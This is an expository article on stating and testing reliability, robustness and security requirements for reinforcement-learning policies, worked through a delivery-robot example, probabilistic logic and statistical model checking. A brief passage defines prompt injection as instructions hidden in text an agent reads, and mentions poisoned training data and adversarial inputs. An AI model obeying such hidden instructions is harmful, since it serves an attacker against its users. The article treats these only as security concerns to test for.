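# Reliability, robustness and security as requirements for policies learned by reinforcement learning

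## Learned policies and the requirements that reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for picking an action from what the agent observes. In most recent work the rule is a neural network. The method suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as chess (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Many robots and industrial controllers face such tasks. Language-model agents that edit code or look up records do too, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

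A deployed policy should be reliable, robust and secure, but a high average reward guarantees none of these properties. A reliable policy rarely fails, a robust one copes with conditions that its designers did not simulate, and a secure one withstands deliberate attempts to break it.

### A delivery robot

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the states that the agent and its surroundings can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and the reward for each such step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

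Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office door. It can take a corridor, which requires four moves, or a loading ramp, which requires two. It falls off the ramp once in a hundred crossings. Each move subtracts 5 points from its reward, a delivery adds 110 and a fall subtracts 890.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Take the ramp | Ramp | 1 | −5 |
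| Ramp | Cross | Door (end) | 0.99 | 110 − 5 = 105 |
| Ramp | Cross | Fallen (end) | 0.01 | −890 − 5 = −895 |
| Depot | Take the corridor | Corridor, stretch 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Corridor, stretch 1 or 2 | Drive on | Next stretch | 1 | −5 |
| Corridor, stretch 3 | Drive on | Door (end) | 1 | 110 − 5 = 105 |

An episode is one run from the depot to an end state, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many applications discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step *i* by γ^*i* for some γ between 0 and 1. The robot's rewards all count in full (γ = 1). A delivery by the corridor returns 110 − 20 = 90, a delivery over the ramp returns 110 − 10 = 100, and a fall returns −10 − 890 = −900. The robot's only choice is which route to take from the depot, so its policy is either a fixed route or a probability for each route.

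Training mostly starts in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and the next run can begin immediately. The learning algorithm isn't told which route is right. It runs an episode, adds up the rewards, adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with high returns more likely, and repeats. Wirsing and Belzner (2023), in *Towards Systematically Engineering Autonomous Systems using Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the simulator a digital twin. In one of their examples, an agent that only had to follow a moving particle trained for 60,000 episodes of 50 steps each.

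### What the average hides

The two routes have the same expected return. The corridor gives 90 every time, and the ramp gives 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900) = 90. An algorithm that maximises expected return therefore ranks them equally, and would rank the ramp higher if the penalty for a fall were one point smaller.

The two routes are not equally good for the building's manager. A robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day never falls if it uses the corridor, but it falls at least once on about 63 per cent of days if it uses the ramp, since the chance of a hundred clean crossings is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Training can also miss rare failures. The chance of seeing no fall in 50 simulated crossings is about 60 per cent, and the estimated value of the ramp from a run with no falls is 100.

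Raising the penalty for a fall to 10,000 makes the corridor the better route here, but the ramp becomes better again once the chance of a fall drops below about one in a thousand, a threshold that nobody wrote down. Every finite penalty implies an acceptable failure rate, which shifts whenever someone changes another reward. A designer who knows what rate is tolerable does better to state it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, find the same difficulty with language-model agents, which developers mostly compare by mean success rate. That rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. It also does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score but leave safety out of it, because averaging would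 hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes such harm in the other 1%.

### Reliability, robustness, security and safety

Reliability is the probability that a policy meets a stated condition over a stated period under stated operating conditions. For the robot, the condition might be "no fall", the period a hundred deliveries, and the operating conditions a dry ramp; the ramp policy then has a reliability of 0.37. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US standards institute, uses an international definition with the same three parts: performing as required, for a given time, under given conditions.

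The figure of 0.37 holds only under the conditions assumed. Suppose the simulator models a dry ramp, but rain raises the chance of a fall to 20 per cent. The expected return over the ramp then drops from 90 to −100, and the training record shows no sign of this. A policy is robust if it still meets the condition when the environment or the inputs differ from those assumed, within a stated range. A requirement on the robot could set the range as rain up to some intensity, or as any chance of slipping up to 5 per cent.

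The range matters because a definition of robustness without one is too broad. ISO (2025), a draft standard on testing neural networks, describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which no system does. The draft makes this definition usable by having developers specify at the outset which disturbances the system is meant to withstand. It also separates disturbances inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is a disturbance inside the domain, while Austrian German is an input outside it.

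The range of conditions in which a learned policy is safe to deploy can be narrow. *RL-STPA* (2026), a hazard analysis adapted to reinforcement learning, was applied to an agent trained to get past obstacles in wind. After the first round of training and evaluation, the analysis judged the agent safe to deploy only close to its training conditions, with obstacles of constant size and wind of no more than 4.5 m/s. Wider use required extra training stages, with 3 million time steps at each wind level. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, warns that even agents that avoid every pitfall of modelling, training and evaluation may still perform worse than expected in use, either because the design assumed something that the real system cannot supply, such as perfect knowledge of a network's state, or because the environment keeps changing.

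An attacker can deliberately cause failures that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one pattern of glare in a million makes the robot's camera misjudge the edge of the ramp. The pattern occurs by chance once in a million crossings, so it barely affects the reliability figure. But someone who discovers it can reproduce it on the ramp with reflective tape, and the robot then falls every time. Probabilities estimated from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide when an opponent chooses the input. Security means that the policy continues to meet the condition against a deliberate attacker with stated powers, and that the policy and its training are protected from theft and tampering. Protection from tampering covers attacks made away from the ramp, such as altering the simulator so that the robot learns to deliver to the wrong door. NIST lists poisoned training data and stolen models among the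 common security concerns.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that testing security properties such as resistance to prompt injection requires adversarial inputs, which testers find hard to construct systematically. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

Safety is a separate property because it concerns harm. Under the definition NIST adopts, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A robot that never leaves the depot is safe but delivers nothing. A robot that delivers every parcel on time but bruises somebody's ankle once a week is reliable with respect to "parcel delivered" but unsafe. A reliability requirement can also cover safety if its stated condition is about harm, as in "no collision with a person in 10,000 deliveries, with probability 0.999".

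Authors distinguish these requirements in different ways. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as part of reliability, according to both the ISO draft and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*. Rabanser and colleagues also treat robustness as a dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, but they exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find that authors use "safe reinforcement learning" to mean many things, including consistent performance, respect for constraints, a correct objective and a way for humans to intervene. One definition in their collection includes avoiding attacks, and their own definition of safe learning includes robustness.

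Studies use these terms differently, so an agent with a high "reliability" score may have faced altered inputs in one study and only repeated identical runs in another. Neither study necessarily tested it against an attacker. Keeping the three terms separate is useful because each has its own kind of test. Reliability is tested by repeated runs under the expected conditions, robustness by runs under changed conditions, and security by a search for the worst input that the attacker's powers allow.

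### The gap in a life cycle for learned policies

Wirsing and Belzner end their paper by naming reliability, robustness and security together as work still to be done. The paper proposes a development process, from the first requirements to operation, for policies that come from learning or planning. The process grew out of ASCENS, a European research project on systems that adapt themselves. It handles soft optimisation goals, which the policy should meet as well as it can, and hard safety goals, which require that something always or never hold. No policy can guarantee a safety goal in every run in an uncertain environment, so Wirsing and Belzner attach two numbers to each one, a minimum probability that it holds and a minimum confidence in that claim.

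Their particle example has both kinds. The agent should follow the particle as closely as possible while keeping a minimum distance with a probability of at least 0.85, at a required confidence of 0.98. The trained policy ended up just above 0.85, so it may break the distance rule in up to 15 of 100 episodes and still meet the specification.

In their concluding remarks, Wirsing and Belzner list the reliability, robustness and security of policies among the "additional non-functional requirements" that should still be discussed and integrated into the process. Their examples already partly cover the first two. A minimum probability of keeping one's distance throughout a 50-step episode is effectively a reliability requirement. Their second example, a simulated rescue robot that plans its moves during operation, was tested for robustness. Every twentieth step, the robot dropped the victims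 it was carrying and the number of fires rose to ten, and the robot recovered quickly. However, the example has no robustness requirement stating which disturbances the robot must survive and how well. Neither example addresses security, since neither includes an attacker.

### The dispute over "non-functional"

Wirsing and Belzner's phrase uses a term whose meaning has long been disputed. Textbooks divide requirements into functional ones, which say what a system does, and non-functional ones, which say how well it does it. *On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) compared thirteen sources and found no consensus on the second term. One definition referred to "nonbehavioral aspects", while another referred to "behavioral properties", which Glinz took to be an unnoticed mistake in a doctoral thesis.

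His strongest point is that the classification depends on wording. "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" counts as non-functional, and so does a version that requires the probability of unauthorised access to be below 10⁻⁵. A version that requires the database to admit only users with a valid name and password counts as functional, though it is still about security. The same problem arises with the delivery robot. "Fewer than one fall in 10,000 deliveries" sounds like a quality and "take the corridor whenever the ramp is wet" sounds like a function, but a manager could ask for either to prevent the same accident.

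Glinz had earlier proposed dropping the terms "functional" and "non-functional", but came to think this too radical because practitioners need some way to separate functional concerns from the rest. He instead classified requirements by why somebody stated them. A requirement is functional if the main concern is how the system reacts to its inputs, and non-functional if it is an attribute of the system, such as speed or reliability, or a constraint on it. This works reasonably well for ordinary software. It is harder to apply to a learned policy, because the policy consists only of reactions to inputs and its reliability is a property of those reactions taken together.

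Evidence from industry supports this. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) took the requirements labelled as non-functional or quality-related in 11 industrial specifications, split the compound ones, and classified the resulting 530. They found that 74.7% described the system's behaviour, while the rest concerned its representation, such as the platform it must run on. Reliability requirements often described externally visible behaviour, such as a minimum mean time between failures. Among security requirements, excluding those that only cited a standard, only 7% concerned representation.

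The study's specifications came from five companies, none of its example requirements concerns a learned policy, and independent raters agreed so little in a pilot that two researchers did the final classification together. Still, the margin is three to one, so the finding would hold even if many requirements were misclassified. Only 18 of the 396 behavioural requirements used probabilities, which bears more directly on learned policies than the three-to-one margin does. Even when describing behaviour, engineers rarely wrote that something must happen at least a certain share of the time.

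Usage has not changed much since. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, still defines non-functional requirements as describing how a system performs its functions. *BT-APE* (2026), a method for sorting requirements with language models, defines them as excluding the behaviours that a system must exhibit, a view that Eckhardt and colleagues' data contradict. Practice around AI agents may be moving towards defining requirements by behaviour. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners and found that requirements turn into criteria for acceptable behaviour as teams watch what the agent does. One practitioner defined acceptance as passing at least the edge cases that the team had collected.

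The label "non-functional" affects how teams work. Eckhardt and colleagues point to earlier interview studies in which teams left non-functional requirements vague, without numbers, and tested them less thoroughly than functional ones. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of practitioners, about 43% said model reliability was a major requirement in their projects, and about 11% said their projects had considered no non-functional requirements at all. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in benchmarks. Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks for AI agents it reviewed, most never state the requirements they test.

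For a policy, then, how a requirement is written matters more than whether it concerns reliability, robustness or security. Glinz observed that the form of a requirement determines how it can be verified: a stated quantity can be measured, but a quality named without one, as in "the robot shall be reliable", can't be checked directly.

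## Writing the three requirements so that they can be checked

### From a goal to a formula

A requirement such as "The robot shall be reliable" can be checked once it states what must hold, for how long, how often, and how much evidence is needed. A test can show that a policy fails a hard goal, such as never falling. A soft goal in Wirsing and Belzner's sense, such as the shortest average delivery time, has no pass mark, so a test can only rank policies by it.

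A hard goal for a learned policy comes with a minimum probability, so Wirsing and Belzner write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for such statements. A PCTL requirement starts with a condition φ on a single state, such as "the robot has not fallen". Temporal operators extend the condition to a whole episode, with □φ ("always φ") true if φ holds in every state and ◇φ ("eventually φ") true if φ holds in at least one. A probability operator then sets the minimum probability, so P≥0.99(□φ) means that φ holds throughout the episode with probability at least 0.99. The ramp policy only just meets this requirement for a single delivery.

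The length of the episode is part of the requirement. The chance of no fall over the ramp is 0.99 for one delivery, 0.37 for a hundred and about 0.00004 for a thousand. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) therefore restrict PCTL to episodes of bounded length in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the particle example. They say they don't know how to interpret such requirements for a system that runs forever, because every possible event then happens almost surely, and they suggest failure rates as one possible solution.

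A formula can also include an exception that the plain sentence leaves out. The particle-following agent had to keep its distance with probability at least 0.85, but φ in the formula is "the distance is at least 0.1, or the agent has come too close at most *n* times so far", with *n* set to 1 or 4. When *n* is 4, an episode can therefore count as a success even if the agent comes too close four times.

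### Chance in the environment and ignorance about it

The probability in a requirement describes chance in the environment, or aleatoric uncertainty. If a robot falls in one crossing out of a hundred, more testing doesn't lower that rate, but it does reduce the tester's uncertainty about the rate, which is epistemic. After 50 crossings without a fall, the true rate might be one in a hundred or one in a thousand. After 50,000 crossings, the tester has a good idea which of the two rates is correct.

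Belzner and Wirsing express this ignorance with a separate operator, C. Their requirement is "P≥p(□φ) and C≥c", which means that φ holds throughout the episode with probability at least p, and that the evidence supports this claim with confidence at least c. They start by treating every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and update this belief with Bayes' rule after each test episode. The confidence is the probability that this belief assigns to values above p. With their values of p = 0.85 and c = 0.98, reaching the required confidence takes 24 test episodes if none violates φ, or 36 if one does.

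Their definition and their calculation do not quite match. The definition allows at most a share 1 − c of verification results to be wrong, whereas the calculation yields a degree of belief, which depends on the starting assumption. The two agree on average if the policies under test have satisfaction probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a policy whose true probability is 0.849 will pass far more than 2 per cent of the time, because testing continues until the belief is strong in one direction or the other. A contract that specifies a confidence should therefore state whether it means an error rate or a degree of belief.

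### One shape for three requirements

Reliability, robustness and security can each be written as a lower bound on the probability that an episode satisfies a condition. From here on, φ denotes this condition on the whole episode, including its "always" or "eventually".

| Property | Requirement | What somebody must specify | Ramp policy, with φ = "no fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | P(φ) ≥ p in the environment M | M, the expected environment | 0.99 on a dry ramp |
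| Robustness | The minimum of P(φ) over all environments in U is at least p | U, the uncertainty set | 0.95 if the chance of a fall can be anything up to 5 per cent |
| Security | The minimum of P(φ) over all strategies in Σ is at least p | Σ, the attacker's possible strategies | 0 if the attacker can lay reflective tape |

With p = 0.95, the ramp policy meets the reliability and robustness requirements but fails the security requirement. A robust policy is also reliable if U contains the expected environment, and a secure policy is also reliable if the attacker's options include doing nothing. Robustness and security do not imply each other, since a set of environments chosen to cover rain does not include reflective tape.

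He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, take both minimums at once. In their games several players move simultaneously, and the designer knows each transition probability only to within an interval. The value of a two-player game is the most the first player can secure when the other player's strategy and the probabilities within the intervals are both the worst for the first player. They want to guarantee, for example, that a drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 95 per cent, "regardless of the actions of other aircraft". Their definition also maximises over the first player's strategies because they ask what the best policy could achieve, but checking an existing policy requires only the two minimums.

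The mathematics of robustness and security is similar enough that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes an uncertain environment as a game against an adversary called nature, which picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most. In practice, robustness and security differ in how a team justifies the set. Weather records and measurement errors can justify U, but to justify Σ the team has to describe what an attacker can see, change and spend. U can also contain dependencies, as in one of the paper's examples, where one transition probability must always be twice another. A designer could use a dependency to express that rain makes the ramp and the yard slippery together, which rules out worst cases that the weather cannot produce.

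Uncertainty from limited data can enter a robustness requirement twice. He and Parker mention that their intervals can come from confidence intervals around measured probabilities, in which case U already allows for the limited data. A team that also requires a confidence c should decide which uncertainty U covers and which c covers, or double counting may lead it to reject a sound policy.

### What the shape leaves out

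A satisfaction probability counts failed episodes regardless of their severity. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses two measures from finance that show the difference. The value at risk at level 0.9 is the smallest bound that the damage stays within at least 90 per cent of the time. Requiring "no damage with probability at least 0.9" means requiring this value to be zero, and the ramp policy meets that requirement. The conditional value at risk is, roughly, the average damage in the worst 10 per cent of cases. For the ramp it is 89 points, because one in ten of those cases is a fall that does 890 points of damage. If the robot carried glass and a fall did twice as much damage, the conditional value at risk would double while the value at risk stayed at zero.

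Secrecy cannot be written as a condition on single episodes. If a competitor watches the delivery robot for a month and reconstructs its policy, no single episode has gone wrong, so checking episodes one at a time cannot reveal the theft. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, treat requirements of this kind as hyperproperties, which relate several runs to one another. A typical one requires that an observer see the same behaviour whatever the secret is. The consistency of an agent across repeated attempts, which Rabanser and colleagues measure, is also a relation between runs. Dimitrova and colleagues also list robustness as a hyperproperty, which fits a different definition of robustness, where a slightly disturbed run must stay close to the undisturbed one.

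Such requirements are harder to check than to write down. There is no general algorithm for checking formulas in Dimitrova and colleagues' logic, though they give methods that prove or refute formulas in part of it. Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder (2014), in *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes*, study the narrower question of how probable it is that a run discloses a given secret to an outside observer. Algorithms can answer this for a broad class of secrets when whoever chooses the actions sees the full state. Bérard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the quantitative questions in general when whoever chooses the actions sees only part of the state.

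The formulas above need a different extension to cover tampered training, because they assume a fixed policy and someone who alters the simulator changes the policy. The extended requirement must apply to all the policies that the altered training could produce.

### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

A published example shows how much can go wrong when a plain sentence is turned into a formula. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety argument for a learned component, and demonstrates it on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses them up at a constant rate.

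The verification team wrote formulas for a model checker, a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula. In the model, a variable *m* records the state of the journey: 0 for travelling, 1 for being in an unsafe zone, 2 for a collision and 3 for arrival at the goal.

| Requirement in words | Formula as printed | What the words seem to call for |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination with energy left, with probability at least 0.6 | P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 | P≥0.6(◇ m = 3) |
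| Spend no longer than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone | Expected time in unsafe zones until m = 2, with no limit given | P≥p(□ "at most 20 steps in unsafe zones so far"), with p still to be chosen |
| Limit collisions with the obstacle | P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1 | P≤0.1(◇ m = 2) |

The collision requirement, that the vehicle "not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1", is ambiguous in English. Taken literally, it would allow the vehicle to hit the obstacle on nine missions in ten. "On any mission" could also mean that the chance of even one collision across all missions must stay below 0.1. Over a hundred missions, that would set a limit of about one in a thousand on the chance of a collision per mission. The formula shows that Imrie and colleagues meant a limit of 0.1 per mission, which is about a hundred times higher.

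The limit of 20 steps is worded as an absolute limit on every mission, but the tests and the model checker cover only the average time per mission. An average of 16 steps, about what the developers measured, is possible even if 76 per cent of missions exceed the limit, since those missions could each spend 21 steps in the zones and the rest none. The printed formula is also a problem. By the convention that He and Parker state, a reward accumulated until some event is infinite on any run where the event never happens. Many missions never reach the goal, so the average should be infinite too. Imrie and colleagues report a finite number, so they presumably evaluated something else.

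The printed formulas for success and collision have their codes swapped. Under the paper's definition of *m*, they require the vehicle to collide with probability at least 0.6 and to reach the goal with probability at most 0.1. The accompanying text and the results make clear that this is a misprint, and the team may well have run the right formulas. Belzner and Wirsing's second example, in which an agent runs to a target past a moving obstacle, has a similar misprint. The printed safety condition requires the agent to stay off the target, but according to the text it should stay off the obstacle.

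Formal notation therefore removes ambiguity without guaranteeing that the formula means what its author intended. Someone who knows the vehicle would immediately spot a formula that made crashing a goal, but only if they could read it. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* reviews sentence templates as a compromise. These have restricted wording and gaps to fill in, and both stakeholders and programs can process them. One for policies might run "In [environment], [condition] shall hold throughout [period] with probability at least [p], shown with confidence [c]". Anyone filling it in for the vehicle would have had to choose a probability for the 20-step limit and a period for the collision limit. The evidence for templates is thin, however. Most of the approaches in the 133 studies reviewed had no validation or only small demonstrations, and few had found users.

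### Who chooses p, the conditions and the attacker

Imrie and colleagues took the 60 per cent success rate from "domain knowledge". The 20-step limit came from a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways a system can depart from its intended behaviour, which found that the risk to the goods becomes substantial at around 20 steps in total. They justify the collision limit by the danger to staff who recover a damaged vehicle, but they do not explain how they arrived at the figure of 0.1. At that rate, an operator with a hundred missions a day would have to accept ten collisions a day. It would be more sensible to divide the number of recoveries that staff can safely handle in a year by the number of missions a year.

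The range of conditions is easier to overlook than p. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements framework for machine learning, draws on a scheme by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson in which a specification of the machine satisfies a requirement only together with assumptions about its surroundings. A learned policy takes many such assumptions from its training data, where nobody has written them down. The vehicle's training and test plans place goals and obstacles uniformly at random, but its requirements do not specify a distribution. When the verification team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle missed both the required success rate and the 20-step limit. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether such starts belong to the expected environment, to an uncertainty set, or to neither.

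Wirsing and Belzner's process includes this decision in the requirements, which describe an adaptation domain, meaning the environments, goals and adverse states in which the system should keep working correctly. Some projects add resilience goals, which list conditions outside that domain from which the system should at least recover. For the delivery robot, a moderately wet ramp might belong to the adaptation domain and an icy one to the resilience goals.

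A security requirement also needs an explicit list of what the attacker can do. No policy can meet a requirement to work "whatever an attacker does", because an attacker who can pick up the robot can defeat any policy. Even "regardless of the actions of other aircraft" covers only the actions that the drone's designers modelled. The list has to be written jointly by the building's owner, who knows who can get to the ramp, and the developer, who knows who can alter the simulator.

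### Ranking requirements that conflict

Real applications have many requirements, and not all of them can be met at once. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that realistic driving applications involve more than 200. The figure comes from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who worked on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Their production code had only about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200.

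Developers who do not rank requirements explicitly end up ranking them in the reward. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, which makes one collision as bad as a hundred steps in the zones. None of the three requirements contains that exchange rate. (The printed reward formula also subtracts these penalties as negative numbers, which would turn them into bonuses.)

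Berducci and Grosu instead rank requirements by class, with safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. In their example, a cart balancing a pole must pass under a hanging obstacle. The cart can only get through by tilting the pole, which violates the comfort requirement to keep it nearly upright. They give an episode 1 point for meeting all the safety requirements, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. An unsafe episode can score at most ¾, so it always ranks below a safe one. The user must still set a safety threshold on the expected discounted cost of violations. Discounting gives late failures less weight. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at step 200 counts for 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

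Censi and colleagues' rulebooks allow finer rankings. Each rule assigns an outcome a number that measures how badly the outcome breaks the rule, and the rules are ordered by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. Developers can also leave two rules unranked, in which case some outcomes are not comparable, and settle the choice later.

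The order of the rules can decide which vehicle the car hits. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s could not stop in time when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path allowed more braking. The car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle when avoiding collisions for which it was at fault took priority over avoiding others. Censi and colleagues conclude that priorities on safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. They would leave the lesser rules to manufacturers.

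A strict order of rules causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a route with a collision risk of one in a billion is preferred to a route with a risk of two in a billion, however slow or illegal the safer route is. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold, and counts only the risk above the threshold. If both routes fall below the collision threshold, both score zero on collisions, and the choice between them depends on the lower-ranked rules. A regulator could supply the basic rulebook, and the designer could add the risk measures. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the idea from choosing single trajectories to choosing policies.

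The result also depends on how each rule measures a violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 driving rules and tried two versions of the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles. One scores a trajectory by its worst intrusion and the other by the sum of its intrusions. Under the first version, a car that comes half a metre too close once ranks below a car that comes ten centimetres too close ten times, but under the second it ranks above it. The paper also compared its rules and priorities with a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories and found good agreement. Such a comparison can reveal a badly chosen measure or priority order before training begins, but it cannot determine what a regulator should require.

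## Estimating reliability from repeated runs

### From episodes to a bound

Testers can estimate the probability that a neural network policy satisfies a requirement by running the policy many times, since nobody can read this probability off the network's weights. This method is called statistical model checking. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of it that needs only a model that a computer can run and can handle models with billions of states. For a requirement such as P(φ) ≥ 0.99, the method has four steps.

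1. Fix the policy. Once the policy settles every choice of action, only chance remains, and all episodes follow the same probabilities.
2. Run *n* episodes. Draw each starting state at random and reset the simulator in between, so that no episode influences another.
3. Mark each episode as a pass if it satisfies φ and as a failure if it does not.
4. Calculate a bound on the satisfaction probability from the two counts, at a confidence chosen beforehand.

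Many testers get the last step wrong by using the usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed failure rate. If the delivery robot crosses the ramp 50 times without falling, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0, even though the robot's true failure rate is one in a hundred. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews the available tools and finds that many use statistical methods that give wrong results more often than their stated confidence levels allow.

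The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, avoids this error. Suppose *k* of *N* episodes fail and the tester accepts a risk of at most δ that the upper bound falls below the true failure probability. The bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability δ, since any higher rate would make so few failures less likely. With no failures the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N), which is 7.5 per cent for 50 clean crossings and δ = 0.02. The guarantee holds for every *N* and every true rate, provided that the episodes are independent and *N* was fixed in advance.

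The Bayesian rule of Belzner and Wirsing starts from a uniform prior, so the posterior for the satisfaction probability after *s* passes and *v* failures is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *v* + 1. With no failures in *n* episodes, the confidence that the satisfaction probability is above *p* is 1 − p^(n+1). The Bayesian confidence equals the one that Clopper–Pearson would give after one additional pass.

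The number of runs depends mainly on how rare the permitted failures are. For 98 per cent confidence, the Bayesian rule requires:

| Required probability *p* | Runs if none fails | Runs if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 389 | 580 |
| 0.999 | 3,910 | 5,831 |

A run without failures must therefore last for about 3.9 divided by the permitted failure rate. The amount of testing needed also grows in proportion to the period over which the robot must work without failure. To show that the robot completes a hundred deliveries without a fall with probability 0.99, a tester needs 389 blocks of a hundred deliveries, all without a fall, or 38,900 deliveries in total.

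### The delivery vehicle's test results

In a study by Imrie and colleagues, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal with probability at least 0.6. It did so in 602 of the development team's 1,000 trials, and the team passed it on for verification as meeting its requirements. But that result gives only about 55 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 0.6.

The margin is too small for the number of trials. The standard error of an observed rate near 0.6 is about √(0.24/n), or 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 trials, but the vehicle cleared its limit by only 0.2 points. Confidence of 98 per cent requires a margin of about two standard errors. If the true rate were 60.2 per cent, reaching that confidence would take about 250,000 trials.

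A separate verification team ran 500 more trials and measured a success rate of 60.8 per cent. Pooling both sets raises the confidence only to about 62 per cent. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the journey, for which a model checker calculated a success rate of 60.4 per cent. The calculation is exact for that model, but the model's transition probabilities are estimates. Even 5,000 direct trials with a 60.4 per cent success rate would give a confidence of only about 72 per cent.

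The vehicle hit the obstacle in 5.4 per cent of the 500 verification trials, which gives more than 99.9 per cent confidence that it meets the collision limit of 0.1. The same trials do not establish whether it meets the requirement for reaching the goal, because it has almost no margin there.

In the verification team's 250 targeted trials near the obstacle, the vehicle reached the goal 57.6 per cent of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advised revising the training and test plans. This is sensible, but the evidence on the success rate is weak here too. With 144 successes in 250 trials, the Bayesian rule still gives about a one in five chance that the true rate is above 0.6. The requirement specified no confidence level, so the teams compared averages with limits throughout, and neither the pass nor the failure on success rate is well established.

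### Stopping at the first pass

Testers can reduce the number of runs by checking the result after each one and stopping as soon as it is good enough. Belzner and Wirsing's verification algorithm works this way, accepting the policy once the confidence reaches 0.98 and rejecting it once the confidence falls to 0.02.

That is why a policy with a true satisfaction probability of 0.849 passes too often. It passes if its first 24 episodes are all clean, which happens 2.0 per cent of the time and already equals the whole error rate that 98 per cent confidence suggests. With one failure it can still pass at episode 36, and with two at episode 47. The probability that it has passed by then is 4.0 per cent, and later checks raise it further. A single check at a fixed number of runs would have kept the error at about 2 per cent.

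After a given set of episodes, a Bayesian's belief about a policy is the same whatever made the tester stop. But a buyer who wants to limit how often bad policies are accepted needs an error rate, which depends on how the tester decides when to stop.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if testing goes on indefinitely, the probability that ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value at every step can be zero. Such an interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ only for a single number of runs chosen in advance. As runs accumulate, the observed rate will repeatedly differ from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of its standard error. Kueffner and colleagues found six earlier publications on MDPs that mistakenly assume ordinary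 intervals hold at every step, and say that this invalidates their proofs of correctness.

A confidence sequence gives the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all its intervals contain the true value, however long testing continues. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to divide δ among the planned checks, for example by giving the *i*-th check a share proportional to 1/i². This is valid, but the intervals are wider than necessary because the method doesn't account for successive checks using mostly the same episodes.

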